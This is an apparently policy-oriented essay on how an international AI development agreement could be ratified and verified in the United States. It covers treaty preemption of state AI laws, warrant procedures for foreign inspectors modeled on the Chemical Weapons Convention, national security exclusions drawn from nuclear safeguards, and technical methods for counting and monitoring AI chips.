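An international agreement might displace state law even without a direct conflict. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had made executive agreements with Germany and other countries that favored voluntary settlement of claims on those policies. The agreements did not expressly override state law, but five justices thought California was interfering with the president's policy.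 SB 53 and the RAISE Act are also largely disclosure laws, so an executive agreement on AI might put parts of them at risk without a vote in either chamber of Congress.

Conservatives have traditionally led the defense of states against treaties, but on AI a Republican administration wants to block state laws. In *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, Quinlan (2025) reported on one attempt in Congress that November. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI.

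In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

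The people most likely to defend state AI laws against a treaty therefore include many who favor regulating AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase these laws. That argument does not rule out Congress preempting them by statute, but it would count against an executive agreement that had the same effect.

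Some Republicans would object too. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and the moratorium's supporters gave up on it. Still, Republican governors had been among its critics. A treaty that preempted state law could lose senators in both parties who might otherwise support it, making a two-thirds majority even harder to reach. Supporters of preemption might welcome the result, but some would dislike getting it through an agreement with China.

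### Clauses that would answer the objection

The Senate can deal with most of these concerns when it approves a treaty. It could start with a declaration that the treaty is not self-executing:

> The provisions of this Agreement are not self-executing in the United States. No decision of a body established under it has effect in American courts unless an act of Congress so provides.

In 1992, the Senate declared that the main provisions of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights were not self-executing, meaning that courts could not enforce them without legislation from Congress. A similar declaration for an AI agreement would give the House a say and let Congress decide which state laws to displace. It would also prevent a court from using the agreement alone to invalidate a state law, as the California appeals court did with the UN Charter in *Fujii*.

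Other countries would bear the risk that Congress never passes the law. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections.

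Congress can be slow even when it is willing to implement a treaty. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. A similar delay would make the MIRI draft's 120-day timetable for chip clusters impossible to meet.

It is better for Congress to pass the necessary law before the United States joins a treaty. The Senate approved the Genocide Convention in 1986, but the United States did not formally join until 1988, after Congress had made genocide a federal crime. If an AI agreement took effect only once both the United States and China had the necessary laws in place, neither would have to limit its companies while waiting for the other. This would delay the agreement's start, and developers could keep training larger models in the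 meantime. Congress could also repeal its law afterward, so other parties would want prompt notice of any change.

For people who fear that a treaty could override the Bill of Rights, the Senate could add a statement of constitutional supremacy:

> Nothing in this Agreement requires or authorizes the United States to take an action that its Constitution prohibits. If the United States concludes that this provision prevents it from performing a duty, it will notify the other parties within 30 days and propose another way to achieve the same purpose.

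After *Reid*, the first sentence is unnecessary in American law, but it does little harm at home and addresses a fear many voters hold. It is less welcome abroad. When the United States attached similar language to the Genocide Convention, several European governments objected that a country cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. They also could not tell in advance how much the United States was refusing to do, because the reservation let the United States interpret the Constitution for itself.

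The problem would be worse in an arms control agreement, where China could demand the same exception. American courts can check a president who invents a constitutional excuse, but China has no comparably independent courts. The sample's second sentence limits the damage. If a court blocked the collection of some training data, the United States would have to suggest another way to verify compliance, such as measuring the data center's power use. It would be better still to remove, before anyone signs, the duties that are likely to fail in court, starting with the MIRI draft's ban on publishing and teaching certain research.

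A federalism understanding would address the states:

> The United States will carry out this Agreement through federal law. The Agreement does not displace stricter state laws on AI unless a developer cannot obey both or Congress provides otherwise. The Agreement does not require state officials to enforce it.

The federalism understanding that the Senate attached to the civil rights covenant in 1992 would be a poor model for an AI agreement because it left matters outside federal jurisdiction to state and local governments. Other countries would reasonably ask what happens if Texas does not act, since a company could move a prohibited training run there. The first sentence of the sample avoids this problem by making the federal government responsible throughout the country.

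With that promise in place, stricter state laws would do little harm to other countries, because a safety rule in California does not weaken a national cap. State disclosure laws would need more care where they might reveal information another government had supplied in confidence. American companies would lose the single national standard that might have persuaded them to support the agreement. Their allies in Congress could still try to add preemption to the implementing bill. The dispute that defeated the Obernolte-Trahan compromise could then keep the United States out of a treaty the Senate had already approved.

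## Foreign inspectors in American data centers

Foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, have been visiting privately owned chemical plants in the United States since May 2000. Before the visits could begin, the Senate and then Congress had to decide what would happen if an owner refused entry. An AI agreement would raise the same question about data centers. Scher and colleagues modeled the challenge inspections in the MIRI draft on those in the convention.

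### What the Senate accepted in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for two kinds of inspection of private industry. Governments declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW visits those plants in routine inspections to check that the declarations are accurate. A challenge inspection can take place anywhere on a member's territory, including at undeclared sites.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, requires that the host government get at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. After they arrive, the host must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours and let them inside within 108 hours. Citizens of the accusing and accused countries cannot serve on the team. The host must allow as much access as it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property and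 searches. If it allows less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means.

The convention therefore left room for American search warrants but did not require them, and opponents objected to this. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* predicted that voters would grow angry once an inspector arrived and demanded an exhaustive search of a company's plants, products, files and databases. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written soon after the Senate vote, the law professor Ronald Rotunda asked how inspectors looking for evidence of a crime could conduct intrusive searches with no procedure for seeking a warrant. He was a little surprised that liberals had supported the treaty anyway.

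Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had already pressed the Clinton administration into a compromise. It became Condition 28 of the Senate resolution approving the treaty (U.S. Senate, 1997). Before ratifying, the president had to certify that the government would get a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. A routine inspection would need only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

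The Senate approved the convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Lott voted for it and Helms against. President Clinton told Congress, in a message reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that the 28 conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Condition 18 barred sending chemical samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Under Condition 16, if an OPCW employee disclosed an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, the United States would eventually withhold half its annual contribution unless the organization waived the employee's legal immunity or the company was satisfied.

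Senators struck out another proposed condition, which would have required the president to reject inspectors from countries that sponsored terrorism or had violated American nonproliferation law. A similar condition on an AI agreement might exclude every Chinese inspector.

### Getting through the gate

Congress wrote the procedure into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The OPCW first notifies the US National Authority, a federal office that must authorize every inspection. For a routine inspection, the office should send the owner written notice within six hours, giving the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the site. For a challenge inspection, the office can decide when to notify the owner, but it must pass on the accusing country's evidence.

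The government then asks the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government goes to a federal judge, normally without the owner there to argue.

The judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if a sworn statement shows that the site has to report its chemicals, that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure, and that the visit is within the annual limits. Most plants can have only one routine inspection a year, and the whole country can have no more than 20 at plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals. A routine inspection doesn't require any suspicion of the owner, but for a challenge inspection the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act and describe exactly what it wants to search. Under the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention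 Regulations*, Commerce officials, not the foreign inspectors, obtain and execute the warrants.

An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not accompany them, which keeps the visit from also becoming a pollution or workplace safety check. The president can object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection. The inspection cannot extend to financial, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. Samples must stay in the country, so other members have to trust analysis done in American laboratories.

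The act also lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security interests. The convention gives its members no such power, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection. A president who used this power to refuse one would be acting lawfully under the act but breaking the treaty. If Congress put the same clause in an AI statute, China would have good reason to claim the same power.

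### The inspection record

By November 2008 the OPCW had completed 100 inspections of American industry, about one a month. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), the Commerce Department agency that hosts the inspectors at private sites, said no loss of confidential business information had been reported. The bureau also helps plants prepare once they learn of an inspection, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*.

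This record counts against the predictions of 1997, but it is weaker evidence about espionage, because a company may not know what an inspector has learned and the bureau was reporting on its own program. The MIRI draft would allow inspectors to stay at data centers permanently, and a dozen short visits a year are little evidence of how American companies would react to that.

No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so no American judge has had to decide whether a foreign government's accusation amounts to probable cause. In Condition 13, the Senate directed presidents to seek one if they have persuasive information about a violation that threatens American security. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested one after the 2018 chemical attack in Douma instead of launching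 airstrikes.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

The two kinds of warrant in the 1998 act come from Supreme Court cases about more ordinary inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Court sided with him but held that a city inspecting a whole area under reasonable standards can get a warrant without evidence about a particular apartment. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the rule to business premises, in that case a locked warehouse.

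Federal law allowed workplace safety inspectors to enter businesses without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor could turn away inspectors who had no warrant. The agency could get a warrant by showing either that it had chosen the business under a neutral plan or that it had specific evidence of a violation, which did not have to meet the criminal standard of probable cause.

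Under *Barlow's*, a judge could arguably approve a challenge inspection on an administrative warrant backed by specific evidence, so the Senate may have required more in 1997 than the Constitution did. Rotunda's point about looking for evidence of a crime counts against this, since courts require more when a search is really a criminal investigation. Either way, the government could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by using foreign inspectors, because they would enter on federal authority with federal agents.

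The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, whose owners know to expect them. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard and set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

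*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow this exception is. The city wanted police to be able to read hotel guest registers on demand. Hotels had long needed licenses, but five justices refused to treat them as closely regulated because running one did not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". They noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

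Data centers would fail this test today. They mostly store files and run websites and business software, and no federal law licenses them for AI safety. State AI laws mainly require disclosure.

A federal licensing law limited to large clusters of AI chips would have a better chance, particularly if judges accepted that training on them could be dangerous. The industry need not have a long history of regulation. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court observed that such a requirement would always exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. These are useful precedents for continuous monitoring, but the inspectors are American officials. The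 Supreme Court has never considered whether the exception covers a foreign government's officers.

The MIRI draft's low monitoring threshold would also make the case harder, because it would cover some university laboratories and small companies, whose owners have less reason than a gun dealer to expect inspections.

Without the exception, resident inspectors would be difficult to authorize. An administrative warrant under the 1998 act has start and end dates, so it does not suit a camera that runs continuously. The government could make consent to inspection a condition of a license, but courts sometimes reject conditions that require people to give up a constitutional right. The 1998 act also forbids federal agencies from making contractors waive their constitutional rights for chemical inspections, and a similar rule for AI would protect the large cloud companies that sell to the government.

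The exception would help least with undeclared sites. The junkyard owner in *Burger* had no license either, but the police could see that he was running a junkyard. A windowless building that uses a lot of electricity might contain AI chips or a bitcoin mine, and inspectors would have to go inside to find out which.

### A challenge inspection in Ohio

Suppose China suspects a private data center near Columbus, Ohio, of hiding 500 H100 chips. Congress has made it a crime to operate an undeclared cluster of that size and has copied the 1998 inspection rules into its AI law. The United States agrees to an inspection, which requires its consent, and the Executive Council calls for it at 6 p.m. on a Thursday. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors must have access by 6 p.m. on Friday.

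By 8 p.m., federal officials have chosen a team from the list of approved inspectors and given the owner written notice, including the Chinese evidence. An hour later the evening shift goes home. The draft agreement lets officials from a member country inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site during the wait. But going through employees' bags and cars is a search under the Fourth Amendment, and nobody has a warrant yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting inspectors check trucks but not people or their personal cars.

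The FBI might be able to stop people from moving equipment for a few hours while it sought a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court let police keep a man out of his home for about two hours while they sought one. But the police in that case already had probable cause, and the FBI might not have it.

At 10 p.m. the owner's lawyer refuses entry. Government lawyers work through the night on a sworn statement for a federal magistrate judge, who can consider it by telephone or email. If the government has shipping records for the chips and an employee's photographs of the server racks, the judge might sign a warrant at 4 a.m. Federal agents normally have to wait until 6 a.m. to carry out a search, unless the judge finds good cause to start earlier. The inspectors could still get inside 12 hours before the deadline.

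The evidence might be much weaker, though, such as a satellite image of new cooling equipment and an intercepted phone call that China's intelligence service will not describe in detail. The draft allows a challenge inspection on "credible information". Both governments may think this evidence qualifies, but a judge who cannot tell where the call came from, or whether it is genuine, may not find probable cause.

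If the judge refuses the warrant at 5 a.m., the FBI has 13 hours to find stronger evidence. It can ask the electric company for records and question chip suppliers, but companies usually get days to answer a subpoena. The inspectors are still outside at the 6 p.m. deadline, and the United States has broken the agreement because it followed the Constitution.

American courts can act within 24 hours, but the government may not be able to gather enough evidence in that time. If it failed, the United States would have voted for an inspection and then not admitted the inspectors, and China might suspect that the refusal was deliberate. China could raise a formal dispute, which would give the United States five days to explain. A blocked inspection would also make it easier for China to argue that the draft entitled it to attack the data center.

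### Fixing the procedure

The most useful change would be to write the warrant process into the agreement:

> If the owner of a site refuses entry, the inspected Party will apply within 12 hours for any warrant its law requires. It may then take up to 96 more hours to provide access. During this time it will prevent the removal of AI hardware, as far as its constitution allows. If a court refuses the warrant, the Party will, within 48 hours, propose another way to resolve the concern.

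The United States would then have up to 120 hours, about as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows between minimum notice and entry. The last sentence adapts the convention's rule for host countries that cannot give full access. In the Ohio case, the government could instead offer the data center's electricity records, or the owner might let an American engineer count the server racks.

The extra four days would make cheating somewhat easier. An operator can erase the records of a training run in minutes, so even the 24-hour rule would not prevent that. Removing 500 chips takes longer, but many of them would fit in a few cars, so copying the convention's exemption for personal cars would be riskier at a data center than at a chemical plant.

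China would also get the extra time, and its courts are unlikely to go against the government's wishes on a search. The United States would need the fixed time limit and the duty to offer an alternative to protect itself if China refused one.

Congress could instead let judges approve challenge inspections under the lower standard from *Barlow's*, and bar prosecutors from using what inspectors find against the owner. Judges would probably refuse fewer inspections, but some developers who had broken the law might escape punishment. This approach would also give up the criminal warrant requirement that Lott and Helms won in 1997, so it could lose votes in the Senate.

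Letting host countries approve inspectors has little downside if it happens in advance. Under the convention's *General Rules of Verification*, members have 30 days to accept or reject each proposed inspector. The MIRI draft similarly provides for lists of approved inspectors and requires both the accusing and inspected countries to approve the team. A country could abuse this by rejecting nearly everyone, so the agreement should set a minimum number of inspectors that each country must accept.

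The inspectors' nationality may matter more to a sovereigntist. The MIRI draft lacks the convention's rule against using inspectors from the accusing country, so Chinese officials could search the Ohio data center. Inspectors from third countries would make the visit easier for Americans to accept. But neither Washington nor Beijing would then have its own experts present, and there may not be enough qualified people elsewhere.

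Escorts would barely weaken verification as long as they could not decide where inspectors looked, but they would be expensive at sites with resident inspectors. According to the U.S. Code, Congress in 1999 allowed the FBI to recover up to $2 million over two years for escorting chemical inspectors, who visited industrial sites only occasionally. In 2000 Congress stopped requiring FBI escorts at plants that destroy chemical weapons, where inspectors stayed for long periods. Congress could make the same exception for declared data centers and have trained Commerce Department staff escort the inspectors instead.

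Annual quotas are meant to prevent harassment. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country adds little protection for the United States, which could already veto each one. If negotiators removed that veto, the limit would matter more, but it could also help a cheater, who might spread chips across far more than 20 small sites. A limit on inspections of each site, like the one for most chemical plants, would protect owners from repeated visits without letting a government know that the year's inspections had run out.

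## National security exclusions and managed access

A warrant settles whether inspectors may enter a building, but not what they may see inside. An American data center may hold trade secrets, private messages and military work. The Constitution doesn't stop the president and the Senate from agreeing to reveal military secrets, so a senator who wants to keep those secrets from foreign inspectors is making a security judgment rather than a constitutional one.

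The United States has used two provisions to deal with this problem at its civilian nuclear sites, which the IAEA has had the right to inspect since 1980. A national security exclusion lets a state exempt sites or activities from inspection. Managed access lets inspectors in but allows the host to shield unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment.

### How the United States opened its nuclear sites

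The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of their civilian nuclear material, but exempts the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China. In the 1960s, other industrial countries worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose commercial secrets while American competitors escaped both. President Lyndon Johnson promised in 1967 that the United States would accept the same inspections at its civilian sites. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), this promise was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

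The resulting agreement, known as the voluntary offer, took effect in 1980. The United States lists civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The United States can remove a site from the list at any time.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons, partly near sites the IAEA was inspecting. The agency responded with a model Additional Protocol, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and accept visits at short notice, usually 24 hours. In June 1998, the United States signed its own version, which kept the whole model text and added two provisions.

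The national security exclusion lets the United States exclude from the agreement any activity of "direct national security significance", along with related places and information. The U.S. government alone decides what qualifies and doesn't have to explain its decisions. The Arms Control Association reported that Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, told senators the United States could "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace". Using the exclusion does not violate the agreement, because the agreement itself allows it. By contrast, the president's power to refuse inspections under the 1998 chemical weapons act has no basis in the chemical weapons treaty.

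The other addition strengthened managed access. Any country with an Additional Protocol can use managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the United States can also use it to protect national security. Under a side agreement, American officials can remove papers from offices, cover displays and computers, log off systems, and restrict the inspectors' instruments to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, told the committee that the government would rely on these measures only where it was confident they would work.

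The committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to 0, and the full Senate gave its consent on March 31, 2004, with two conditions and eight understandings. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that within 180 days, rules for using the national security exclusion and managed access would be in force and officials would have assessed the security risks at sensitive sites. One understanding endorsed a letter in which the American ambassador had told the IAEA to expect "full and repeated use" of both provisions. Another gave Congress a fast procedure for blocking the addition of a site. These terms governed relations between the Senate and the president, so the United States did not have to send them to the IAEA.

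Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006. The U.S. Code records Congress's finding that American participation is "completely voluntary". The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times and bars inspectors from countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism. Senators had rejected that second limit for chemical inspections. The act also keeps classified information out of the American declaration. The protocol took effect on January 6, 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

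### Many declarations and few inspections

The United States has made almost 300 sites eligible for inspection under the voluntary offer. According to *IAEA Safeguards*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission web page last updated in December 2020, the IAEA had selected about 20 of them. By then the IAEA was inspecting only one, a store at Savannah River in South Carolina that holds plutonium from the weapons program. An American working paper for the United Nations counted almost 800 inspections since 1980, but the Senate committee found that every inspection between 1993 and 2004 took place at Washington's request.

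The Additional Protocol led to even fewer visits. The United States declared more than 370 activities under it in 2014. Inspectors had made two short-notice visits in the previous five years, according to an American statement reproduced by Iran Watch.

The IAEA had little reason to do more, since it could not expect to uncover a forbidden weapons program in a country that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. American officials described the inspections as a way of showing support for the system. The United States has therefore shown that it can accept inspectors when it controls what they see. Because nobody was using these inspections to look for cheating, they are poor evidence that inspections with such broad exclusions could detect it.

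The US government itself caused the best-known leak when the Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the first draft declaration on its website in May 2009. The 266-page document identified the building and vault where a plant in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the mistake through several agencies and congressional offices. IAEA software had marked every page "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", but that label had no legal meaning in the United States, and the agencies had not added one that did.

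Officials told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security because most of the facts were already public, but they thought that collecting those facts in one document had made them sensitive. A register of American AI chip clusters would create the same problem on a larger scale, and under the MIRI draft China would receive a copy even without a public release.

### Why managed access failed for biology

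The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare biodefense programs, high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made occasional visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations. The draft included managed access and would have let the host largely decide what inspectors saw during an ordinary visit.

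On July 25, 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told delegations in Geneva that the United States would not support the draft and that further changes could not fix it. He argued that the draft would put military and business secrets at risk without making a germ weapons program much easier to detect. The main drug industry lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had long opposed routine visits because a trained visitor might learn a production secret from a plant's equipment. Britain had tried practice visits at its own sites and was more optimistic about managed access. In December Bolton, by then an under secretary of state, led an American attempt to end the negotiations.

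The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a germ bomblet on a Soviet model and a small germ factory in Nevada, both for defensive research. Inspectors could easily have misread such projects.

The nuclear protocol still worked despite a broad national security exclusion because the United States was allowed to keep its nuclear weapons. No country may keep biological weapons, so a laboratory closed to inspectors would be an obvious place to hide them. If the United States had demanded the same exclusion in the biological protocol, Russia could have used it to keep inspectors out of the former Soviet germ weapons laboratories.

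Managed access also works better for uranium than for microbes. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with a plant's records without learning much about how the plant operates. With microbes, the same tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and its owner can sterilize it before a visit. The best evidence is often a sample of the microbe, which may be the company's most valuable secret. If the company covers up what it wants to hide, the inspector may have nothing useful to examine.

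An AI agreement would combine features of both cases. Chips resemble uranium because inspectors can count them without learning what their owner does with them. The software running on them is more like the microbe. An operator can erase it quickly, and a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The agreement's purpose would also be closer to the biological convention's, because the MIRI draft's ban covers armed forces too.

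### What inspectors could check without reading the data

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that governments could start counting chips immediately if they allowed physical access to data centers. Inspectors would check the chips against a declaration and install cameras to make sure none left. The operator could cover customer names, switch off screens and keep inspectors away from the consoles. None of this would expose model weights or users' conversations.

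Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In one method, similar to a financial audit, the operator logs every job and the chip-hours it used, and inspectors check a sample of the entries. The data center passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. An inspector could check a job without reading its data by having part of it repeated in a separate facility that both governments trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Belfield describes a simpler test in which auditors send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditors learn nothing about the content of its work.

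Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. To check this setup, inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code.

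Some Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", a protected area that runs only approved code. To test a finished model, both governments could approve a program that runs there and reports its results without showing either of them the weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined attack by a major state.

Most of the more private methods are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of power use are available now, but a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations still has to be developed. The counters already in Nvidia's H100 are for debugging and would offer weak protection against an operator who wanted to falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that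 secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one design, a secure processor attached to existing chips, which they thought engineers could develop and test in under two years.

Monitoring methods that reveal little about a facility's work also tend to prove little about it. A power meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also tracks network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even if it wrongly flagged only 5% of innocent jobs, 1,000 such jobs would produce about 50 false alarms, each of which inspectors would want to examine more closely. Temporary access to a job's code would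 make the software more reliable, but the owner may want to hide the code most of all.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more foreign inspectors than one signed in the 2030s. This gives senators who dislike foreign inspectors a good reason to fund research on that technology now.

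### Military and civilian work on the same chips

Some exclusions would be easy to define. Amazon and Microsoft run isolated data centers for classified government work, and the United States could exclude those buildings as it excludes nuclear weapons plants.

Much other military work has no dedicated facility. A defense contractor may rent ordinary cloud servers, and an intelligence agency may use the same model as millions of civilians. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A chip can switch from serving a civilian customer to serving a military one in seconds, and a single training run may produce a model that both use.

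The government could exclude particular customers instead, but it would have to identify the racks that inspectors must avoid, which would reveal to China where the military work was. Excluding individual jobs would disrupt cloud companies less, but inspectors would have to accept the label on each job, and a prohibited training run could carry the same label as the analysis of drone footage.

China can claim any exclusion that the United States claims. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, found that China and Russia had left short-notice inspections out of their nuclear protocols. Russia can also withhold anything that would jeopardize its "national interest", which is broader than the American exclusion. These exclusions did the nuclear treaty little harm because it allows both countries to have nuclear weapons.

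The same exclusion could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. China encourages civilian technology companies to work with its military, so it could plausibly claim that most of its large data centers have direct national security significance. It would not have to explain these claims, and American officials would then have to rely on intelligence to find out what was happening inside the data centers.

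Brooks assured senators in 2004 that the American exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exemption". Congress and the press can hold an American administration to such a promise, but nobody in China could hold its government to one. A sovereigntist who insists on a broad, unexplained exclusion would probably protect American secrets but leave the United States knowing much less about China's.

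### Excluding sites, jobs or a share of the chips

Suppose the United States has one million H100 chips in 20 data centers of 50,000 each. Military work occupies 10,000 of them, split evenly between two of the data centers. By the MIRI draft's estimate, 16 H100s can perform about 10^22 operations in a week. The times below show how quickly the chips hidden by each type of exclusion could reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP at that speed.

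| What the United States excludes | Chips hidden from inspectors | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sites with military work | 100,000 | About 3 hours |
| Military jobs, wherever they run | 10,000 if the labels are honest, up to 1,000,000 if not | 27 hours, or as little as 16 minutes |
| A fixed 1% of chips, in separate halls | 10,000 | 27 hours |

Excluding whole sites from inspection is the simplest option to administer, but here it hides ten times as many chips as the military uses. It would also give both governments a reason to put a little military work in every data center. Excluding individual computing jobs looks narrower, but inspectors could not tell how much was being hidden.

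A fixed share would set a known limit on how much each government could exclude, and each government could choose what to put in the excluded halls without explaining its choice. But cloud companies would have to move military work into those halls, which would be expensive and would leave chips idle when the military did not need them.

Excluding even 1% of chips is far too much under the MIRI draft's cap, because the hidden chips could exceed the cap in little more than a day. The same chips would need 16 weeks to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which Belfield would begin extra scrutiny. The United States could exclude only about 3,000 chips if they were to stay below that level for a year.

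Percentages would also favor the country with more chips. If China had 200,000 chips, a 1% share would let it exclude only 2,000, and it would probably demand the same 10,000 as the United States. Letting each country exclude the same number would be easier to negotiate and would give both the same capacity to cheat.

The agreement could allow a larger exclusion if it restricted how the hidden chips were connected:

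> Each Party may keep AI chips with the computing power of up to 10,000 H100s in halls that inspectors do not enter, and need not explain its choice of halls. Before a hall opens, inspectors will count its chips and confirm that they are connected in groups of no more than 128, with links between groups too slow for training. Afterward, they may check seals on the hall and measure its power use and outside network traffic.

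A group of 128 chips would need about 24 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about three months to reach 10^24. The clause would therefore work with a cap near Belfield's level but not with the MIRI draft's lower cap, which would require groups of about 16 chips. Inspectors would have to reenter the hall whenever the operator replaced chips or cables, so the military would need to remove its data before each visit.

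The Pentagon would probably object that it could not train large models in these halls. It would have to train them in inspected data centers and rely on managed access to protect the code and data. Verification would also be weaker, because a government that had stolen a powerful model or trained one in secret could still run it on the hidden chips and use it for prohibited research.

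## Verification by national authorities

Exclusions and managed access limit what a foreign inspector can see. Negotiators could also leave verification to governments instead of an international inspectorate. Each country could watch the other with satellites and spies. It could also inspect its own companies and report the results to its treaty partners, or send its own officials to the other's sites, as the Soviet Union did in Utah from 1988.

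### Watching from outside

Diplomats call satellites and other intelligence "national technical means". The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, relied only on these for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. No foreign inspectors came to American soil under the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

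This method works best on things that are large and hard to move. In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking spacecraft but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

An alleged violation involving a cruise missile was much harder to prove. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one with a range banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it, and American officials could not publish their best evidence without exposing how they had obtained it. NATO did not formally endorse the accusation until December 2018.

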